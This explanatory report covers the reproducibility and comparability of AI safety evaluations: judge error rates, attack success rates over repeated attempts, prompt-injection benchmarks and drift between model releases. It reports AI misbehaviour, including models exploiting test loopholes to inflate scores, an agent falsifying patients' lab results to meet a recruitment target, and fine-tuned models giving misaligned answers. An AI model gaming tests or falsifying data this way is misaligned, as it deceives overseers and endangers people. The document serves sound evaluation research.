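One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The annotators also differed among themselves, as some gave almost every run a pass or fail and others more readily chose "not applicable".

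Singapore and Korea had much less trouble with their judge. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% of criteria in Korea's. Singapore's three disagreements affected 8% of its checked runs, because each run has to meet about 11 criteria. The wording of the criteria probably helped, since the institutes asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than "sensitive information". The two exercises used different tasks, languages and models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but any evaluator can easily try asking narrow factual questions.

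In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking puzzles. They first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent, and then each changed different settings. Higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's, so two teams using different temperatures could measure different gaps between the models.

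Some failures had more to do with the test than with the models. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Teams that use the same faulty puzzle will tend to get the same wrong score, so close agreement between them doesn't show that a test is valid. Both models failed every attempt at another puzzle, in which the agent could not download a file it needed, although the file opened normally in a web browser. A team whose test computers had better internet access might have got a different result.

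### Rerunning public scores

Researchers have also tried to reproduce public leaderboard results, though mostly for capabilities rather than safety. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a project that collects benchmark results from many sources in a common format. The project's team reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard. Most scores matched the official ones, and the team traced the exceptions to procedural faults.

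That is encouraging, but rerunning a leaderboard's own tasks is close to a repeatability test, because the second team adopts most of the first team's choices. When teams make their own choices, scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. After a long investigation, they concluded that the scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, and often grades its work. More than two dozen harnesses are in use.

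The harness can affect the score even when one organisation does all the testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges (practice environments for cyberattacks) when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the information the model needs as a long task goes on. A team whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate what the model can do.

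OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness to find out what a model can do, and a fixed harness to compare models. So an evaluator who reports that a model can't complete a cyberattack should also say how hard they tried. In a UK test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

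Decisions made after a run can have effects just as large. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting loopholes in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Another team that had the same logs but skipped this review would have reported more than double METR's final figure.

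### Allowing for the laboratory

To apply the ISO variance model, suppose that one team's refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 points from run to run, and that systematic differences between teams have a standard deviation of 3 points. These figures are invented, but the second is modest next to the spread in the SQuAD2.0 scores. The reproducibility standard deviation is then

√(0.8² + 3²) ≈ 3.1 points

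Scores from two different teams can therefore differ by up to about 8.6 points with no real difference between the systems.

If each team averaged ten runs, the range would shrink only from 8.6 to 8.3 points. Averaging the scores of four independent teams would help more, giving a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a single run by one team. The teams could also agree on more of the protocol, which would bring their scores closer together but make them more likely to share an error.

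Until several teams have tested the same snapshot, a developer should say that its published interval covers only variation within one team.

### Can an outsider repeat a published evaluation?

To reproduce a score, an outsider needs the model, the test items and a full description of the protocol, which is often missing. In Every Eval Ever's data, model providers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so the rates for safety tests may differ.

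Even a familiar metric can be ambiguous without such details. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. The team found that people report it per token, per word or per byte. These numbers aren't directly comparable.

Every Eval Ever's format has fields for who produced a result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. Contributors can also add the model's response to every prompt. They can leave fields blank, which keeps old results usable and makes the gaps visible. If two results conflict, the database keeps both. The same team's Evaluation Cards document results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks. These tools make it easier to see why two scores differ, but companies can still withhold their settings.

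For tests of agents, OpenAI recommends that reports also give the harness, the tools, the safeguards, and the budget in tokens, time and attempts. It also wants evaluators to state which claim the test supports and how they checked for problems such as cheating and refusals. A second team would need almost all of this information to reproduce the score. OpenAI exempts details that are confidential or would endanger security, but these may be the most important details in safety tests.

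Cost also makes scores hard to reproduce. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing its collected results would cost up to $370,000. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing power and are common in current safety testing.

### Withholding dangerous test items

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A set of questions about making nerve agents, with reference answers for the judge, could help someone make them. A jailbreak that worked in a test may also work on the public product. Publishing even a harmless test can spoil it, because developers may train on the items, deliberately or not. According to AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold hazardous datasets and jailbreak details.

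But when the items are secret, nobody outside the company can check whether they are realistic, whether the answer key is right or whether the judge interpreted the responses correctly. People found the misnamed file in the hacking puzzle because they could read the puzzle and the logs. Similar mistakes in a secret test can go unnoticed for years.

A company can get round this by giving trusted outside evaluators its test items, its model and other internal material before a release, under an agreement not to publish the dangerous parts. OpenAI gave AISI malicious cyber queries for AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and AISI found a single jailbreak that worked across them. Since GPT-5, METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, have had access to records of the models' reasoning when testing OpenAI's models.

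Such tests are valuable, but they don't always reproduce a score independently. When the company supplies the queries, an outside evaluator can check whether the safeguards fail on those queries, but not whether the company chose the right ones. Writing new queries on the same topic also tests the company's choice of queries, although any difference in scores is then harder to explain. Ideally, the evaluator would do both and report the two scores separately.

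Outside evaluators also have to be free to disagree with the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use evaluators they don't own, govern or do other significant business with. Under its conditions, payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluators must keep full editorial control. The letter also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say how their conclusions differ.

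Publishing such disagreements would help solve the secrecy problem. Two evaluators could run the same confidential items on the same snapshot and publish only their scores, their margins of error and the reasons for any gap. Readers would then learn how reproducible the score is without seeing the dangerous questions. They would still have to trust the evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's science and independence.

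Government institutes could do this work without company funding, but they face other pressures. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (November 2026) reported that a US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. Outsiders can't use unpublished government tests to judge a developer's score.

### What official guidance asks for

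Official guidance increasingly treats reproducibility as a requirement, but it covers some safety scores much better than others. NIST released its voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July.

That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and judges when they compare results. It allows different prompts for different models if evaluators want to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. It would therefore permit the different SQuAD2.0 prompts in the pilot, but not the different ways of extracting answers on GSM8K.

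The Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. If the company later withdraws the model, a second team cannot rerun the test, but it can still apply its own judge to the logged responses and find out how much of the score depended on the original judge.

However, the guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, red-teaming, uplift studies or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. Many of its practices would carry over, but evaluators in those areas have to work out for themselves which parts of the protocol to share. Verdicts in those areas also depend most on judgement.

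The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity, according to the Network. (Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluators set out to test rather than a flaw in the test.) A developer could demonstrate reproducibility most directly by having a second team repeat the evaluation and publishing both scores. Publishing the code and settings makes a repeat possible, but it doesn't show whether the second team would get the same score.

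The Network suggests that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This can catch a broken setup, such as a faulty answer parser, but it could also make scores look more reproducible than they are. A team that looks for bugs only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing, even if the developer made the mistake. Evaluators can reduce this bias by setting their protocol in advance and by publishing the score they had before any corrections, as the 2024 pilot did with Singapore's 89.9%.

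## When can two systems' scores be compared?

Scores that any competent team could reproduce may still not show which of two models is safer. The scores may estimate different quantities, or the test may be more accurate for one model than for the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyses both problems for attack success rates. Most of its argument also applies to refusal rates and other scores that depend on a judge.

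### Two conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat these rates as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the 65% were a two-year rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison would be unfair even with a larger trial, which would only estimate the two different quantities more precisely.

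A comparison of two systems' scores is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, is that the scores have comparable estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate). The second, measurement validity, is that each score accurately estimates its own estimand.

For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that an attacker achieves a harmful goal. This probability depends on attackers' goals and how common each one is, what attackers can do (including how many times they can try), and what counts as success. A test only approximates the goals with a list of prompts and the definition of success with a judge.

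Using the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer has trained its model on the test questions, the test will inflate that model's score but not the other's. An identical procedure isn't always necessary either. To compare how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French, evaluators need different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

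### The number of attempts

An attack success rate usually counts goals, not attempts, so it rises as the attacker tries more often. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.02 of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Three developers could correctly report these three different figures for the same model.

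Goals usually differ in difficulty, so the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts from the average p. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. A one-attempt score therefore can't be converted into a hundred-attempt score, and evaluators have to measure both.

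The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose an attack always works against model X for 5% of goals and never for the rest, while each attempt against model Y has a 2% chance of working, whatever the goal. The attack success rate for X is 5% however many attempts are made. The rate for Y is 2% with one attempt and 18% with ten, so Y looks safer than X with one attempt but much less safe with ten.

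Which of two systems looks safer can depend on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 7 scenarios. Without extended thinking, 6.21% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 9 scenarios. With thinking, the model therefore looked slightly less safe by attempts but safer by scenarios. A reader who saw only one of the two rates would miss this disagreement, although a difference of two scenarios out of 14 could easily be due to chance.

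The right number of attempts to measure depends on the attacker. The one-attempt success rate is relevant if the first failure is likely to alert somebody, but the rate over many attempts better reflects the danger if attackers can retry freely.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published study that compared two different kinds of success rate. The study reported success rates of 31% for attack method A and 89% for method B against Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that B was more effective. The earlier researchers judged one response per prompt for method A, but for method B they generated 392 responses per prompt and judged the one that a scoring program rated most likely to be a success.

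With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap between 31% and 89% therefore doesn't show that method B is better. A fairer test would also give method A 392 attempts per prompt.

To see how much the repetition mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran method B's experiment on the same 100 prompts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, so they could calculate both rates for every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings made the model's responses more random.

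Randomness affected the two rates differently because it spread the successes over more prompts. The chance of success fell for many prompts but rose slightly above zero for others. Raising a prompt's chance from 0 to 2% hardly affects the average, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts from 0 to 63%. Most of the apparent effect of the settings on this model came from combining randomness with many attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings can matter by themselves.

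The researchers also tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who claims a new method is effective should first show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

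Even studies that all report a "Top-1" rate may calculate it differently. Some count a goal as achieved if any of several attacks works on it. Others calculate each attack's success rate over all the goals and report the highest. If one attack works on half the goals and another works on the other half, the rate is 100% by the first method and 50% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition ambiguous and the calculation missing from the published code. Evaluators usually can't correct for the difference afterwards unless they logged every attempt.

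### Different prompts, different threats

Prompts can also fail to represent the threat. In the study that supplied the 160 prompts, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not harmful, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. One prompt was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers also checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They concluded that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

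Harmless prompts in a benchmark can reverse a ranking. A model that sensibly answers them will get a higher attack success rate than one that refuses everything on a sensitive topic, even if the first model is better at refusing dangerous requests.

Comparing topics has a similar problem. If attacks succeed on 80% of political prompts and 40% of prompts about crime, the model's safeguards may be weaker on politics, or the test may use easier political prompts. The comparison makes sense if both sets are representative samples of harmful requests from real users. It then shows how often the model complies with such requests on each topic, but not whether its safeguards are weaker on one topic than the other.

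Tests by different developers can rank the same models differently. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a prompt-injection benchmark with 28 scenarios. The probability that an attack succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI's tests of the same type of attack gave the opposite order, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

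OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempts, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two companies also used different attacks and environments. Both rankings could be correct for the threats each company tested, so a buyer should give more weight to the test that better resembles its intended use.

### How a judge can make equal systems look different

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, the judge can favour one system. Let α be the true rate of unsafe responses. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The average score over many runs is then

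expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, X and Y, subtracting one score from the other gives

difference in expected scores = (TPR − FPR) × (α for X − α for Y)

The order is then right on average, as long as the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, but the gap between the systems' scores shrinks. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true difference of 10 points becomes 6.

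If the error rates differ between the systems, even the order can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally unsafe and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from the accuracy and scores in their example:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsafe responses | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
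| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each system, but it misses more unsafe responses on X and flags more safe responses as unsafe on Y. An evaluator who checked only the judge's accuracy would not notice this difference, and a larger test would make the false 14-point gap look more certain.

There is some evidence that such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response for a harmful one. Claude 2.1 gave this kind of response frequently, and other models rarely did. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge put it at 64% and 36%. These two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking was wrong.

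*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on responses to attacks. On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, one judge was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to plain harmful requests, and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Guessing would give 50%. These figures understate how accurate judges are over a whole evaluation, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged. That removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful.

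Errors that affect all systems equally distort a ranking less. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, randomly flipped labels at realistic error rates in 1,000 simulations. Model rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper cautions that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which favours one system over another.

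### False alarms when failures are rare

Modern models often fail so rarely that false alarms make up most of the score. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%. The expected score is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0387

or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. More than three quarters of the flagged responses are safe. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the score falls only to 3.4%. A reader would see a small improvement where there had been a large one.

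Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a model never gives an unsafe response and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, an attacker who makes 100 attempts per goal will appear to succeed on about 63% of the goals. Real errors may cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above zero.

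*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example in which correcting for a judge's false alarms changed which attack method looked best. The researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The method with the highest original rate, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per goal, had the lowest rate after this correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped less, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

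### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula for the expected score gives the true rate:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the score of 3.87%, this gives (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 0.01, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set.

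The estimates need a large calibration set when failures are rare. Suppose people label 500 responses as safe, and the judge wrongly flags 15 of them. The estimated FPR is 3%, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 4.5%. Even if the TPR is known exactly, the corrected rate for a score of 3.87% could be anywhere from below zero to about 2.7%. A negative rate is impossible, so the evaluator would have to report that the true rate might be close to zero. With 5,000 labelled safe responses, the range would narrow to roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

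The correction also becomes unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR. If they are 55% and 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. The judge's verdicts are then unrelated to safety, so no calculation can recover the true rate from them.

A correction can make a comparison worse if evaluators use the same error rates for both systems to reduce labelling work. In the example of two equally unsafe systems, the average TPR is 83% and the average FPR is 23%. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 38% for X and 62% for Y, so the false gap grows from 14 points to about 23.

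Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real data. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. These are tests of knowledge, not safety, but the judge's task is similar. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers, and its results depended heavily on the method of correction:

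| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected judge scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with error rates shared by both models widened its lead. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

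Prediction-powered inference was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead. It estimates the unsafe rate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. For example, suppose people rate 10% of a sample of 200 responses as unsafe, while the judge flags 15% of that sample and 17% of all 2,000 responses. This suggests that the full set is slightly less safe than the sample, so the method raises the 10% by some fraction of the two-point difference. The fraction gets smaller as the judge gets worse, and a useless judge doesn't change the estimate at all. The method needs separate human labels for each model, so comparing many models is expensive.

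Fiedler recommends checking, before any scores are corrected, that TPR − FPR is large for each model and similar between models. This check can miss problems. In the example of two equally unsafe systems, TPR − FPR is 60 points for both, even though the judge favours X. In Fiedler's comparison on mathematics questions, the check showed no clear difference between the models, but correcting the scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two were almost exactly level. Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates for each model, as Fiedler also advises, and avoid declaring a winner when the scores are close.

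### Identical prompts or the best prompts for each model?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to use the same judge for every model, but not always the same prompts. Sharing a judge is sensible but not enough to make scores comparable, because the judge's error rate can differ between models. Choosing prompts is harder, because tests that use identical prompts and tests that use the best prompts for each model estimate different quantities.

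A real difference between two systems is easier to detect when both receive the same prompts. Suppose chatbot X fails on 40 of 400 harmful prompts and chatbot Y on 28, a gap of 3 points. If each chatbot had received a separate random sample of prompts, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 3.9 points, and the gap could be due to chance. If both had received the same prompts and both failed on 24 of them, the margin would be only about 2.2 points. Sharing prompts removes much of the luck of drawing an easy or difficult set.

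They also prevent evaluators from working harder on one model than on another. A developer knows its own model best, so it may quickly find a good prompt for that model but run a competitor's model with the default settings.

But the same prompt does not suit every model equally well. This matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model will keep rewording the request until it works.

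A comparison can also be unfair when every system faces identical attacks. Anthropic tested the GPT-5.6 variants on a prompt-injection benchmark whose attacks came from a competition in which people had attacked several models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those models, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. Anthropic also prefers to supplement fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which the attacker learns from the model's responses, because a model can resist well-known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

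Even when evaluators send the same prompts to two systems, they may not be testing the models they think they are. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score describes the whole product fairly well, but it may greatly underestimate the main model. Anthropic's prompt-injection comparison had a related problem. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through public services that might have had some. If they did, the test made the competitors' models look safer than they are on their own.

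Tuning prompts for each model avoids some of these problems but makes it easy to inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 tasks, and the model has a true success rate of 50% with each. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 59% on average, just by luck. An evaluator who does this for one model but tries only one prompt on another gives the first an advantage of about 9 points. Testing the chosen prompt on separate tasks removes this advantage.

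The evaluator also has to put comparable effort into each model, for example by allowing the same number of prompt revisions, hours of expert work and tokens. Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good elicitation, because experts may have more experience with one model. But they make it clear that the scores estimate what each model can do after a stated amount of work. The Network asks evaluators to record each change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results. These records would let readers check whether the effort was similar.

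Testing models with a standard prompt and testing them after equal tuning can produce different rankings. Suppose model X completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks with a standard prompt and model Y completes 30%, but after equal tuning X completes 45% and Y 60%. Model Y is then less dangerous than X when the user is casual, but more dangerous when the user is determined. An evaluator who publishes only one pair of scores is choosing which kind of user the comparison covers.

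## What changes between one model release and the next?

Developers often publish a new model's scores beside its predecessor's, and a lower attack success rate looks like an improvement in safety. This comparison has to meet the same conditions as any comparison of two systems, but the two measurements may be months apart, and both the product and the test have usually changed between them.

Comparability over time is probably the NIST criterion that is hardest for AI systems to meet. The developer of a certified security product can list what a patch changed and argue that the old evidence about everything else still holds. After a language model is retrained, though, no list of changes shows which old results still hold.

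### Why a small update can affect anything

To make a model better at programming, a developer trains it on examples, adjusting its parameters slightly each time so that the desired output becomes more likely. The same parameters produce the model's medical advice and its refusals to help with crime. Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that adjusting them "can change behavior anywhere".

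Kaplan reviews several examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training using only harmless data. Such effects can be too small for an ordinary test to detect. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, roughly ten times the 0.07% rate without fine-tuning. At the higher rate, a test with 200 prompts would still produce only one or two such answers on average.

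Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and attach adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters for particular tasks. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), merging several adapters may invalidate the assumptions evaluators made when testing each one.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models to give medical advice. Some training sets contained only correct advice, some only subtly harmful advice, and others a mixture. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly, and its behaviour worsened as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before it answers. Its answers hardly changed when up to three-quarters of the training set was harmful, and worsened only at 90%. But when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the same fine-tuned Qwen models, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An updated model could therefore pass a safety test on its default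 settings and still behave badly for a customer who turns reasoning off to save money.

A single overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with questions about seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score stayed the same, although the scores for two of the seven changed noticeably. If one of seven equally weighted scores rises by 14 points and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 2.

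Kaplan's method starts with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and how much it varies shows how large a difference between two releases must be to indicate a real change. Kaplan made the changes deliberately in small models, so the experiment shows what changes an update can cause but not how often companies' updates cause them.

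### What a product name covers

Besides the model's parameters, a company can change the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation), the filters that screen requests and responses, the tools the model can use, and how its servers run the model. Any of these changes can alter an evaluation score, and the company can make all of them without changing the product's name.

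*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders rated the strength of harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and of helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

In October 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API, the interface that programmers use. They compared the results with August results for the same model name from another benchmark, SpiralBench. Harmful behaviour scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviour in August, but in October helpful behaviour scored higher by a similar factor.

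The older ChatGPT-4o got roughly the same results on both dates, so a difference in the test set-up is a less likely explanation. But the comparison covers only 14 conversation starters, and two different teams ran the tests. The model name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can redirect to a new snapshot at any time.

Kirgis and colleagues also found differences between the API and the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered these API models specifically for evaluating the chat product. ChatGPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the score was higher on the website, but the gap was smaller. Most evaluators use the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so they could miss a change that affects only the website.

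*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. On 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. With a popular jailbreak added, GPT-4 went from 78 in March to 31 in June, and GPT-3.5 from 100 to 96. GPT-4 had clearly become more cautious. GPT-3.5's rise on the plain questions is only six answers, so it may be partly due to chance.

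Some of the drift that Chen and colleagues measured on other tasks was a change of format. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code despite the instruction to return only code. Once they removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March, so GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems even though it followed that instruction less well.

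A change in format could distort a safety score in the same way. GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions shrank from an average of more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A judge that searched for particular phrases might have recorded a change in the refusal rate when only the wording had changed. Chen and colleagues avoided this by labelling every response by hand.

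### Are newer models safer?

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent a target that it may be able to reach only by breaking the rules. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they would qualify. Every scenario has two versions, which put different kinds of pressure on the agent. Four language models judged the runs, and the misbehaviour rate is the share of runs whose median verdict was a deliberate violation.

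| Model family | Older and newer version | Older version's rate | Newer version's rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
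| MiniMax M | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max, 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only the increases for Grok and GPT have 95% intervals that exclude zero. If none of the nine pairs differed, chance would produce two or more intervals that exclude zero about 7% of the time, so these two results are fairly good but not conclusive evidence of regressions. Li and colleagues used only one set of agent software, and no people checked the judges' verdicts.

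Two studies of jailbreaks also found that newer models were not always safer. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used automated searches to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded most often against the third generation and least often against the fourth. Mitra ran only three searches per model and doesn't claim statistical significance. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models and found that the newest, Fable 5.1, was less resistant to attacks than Fable 5.

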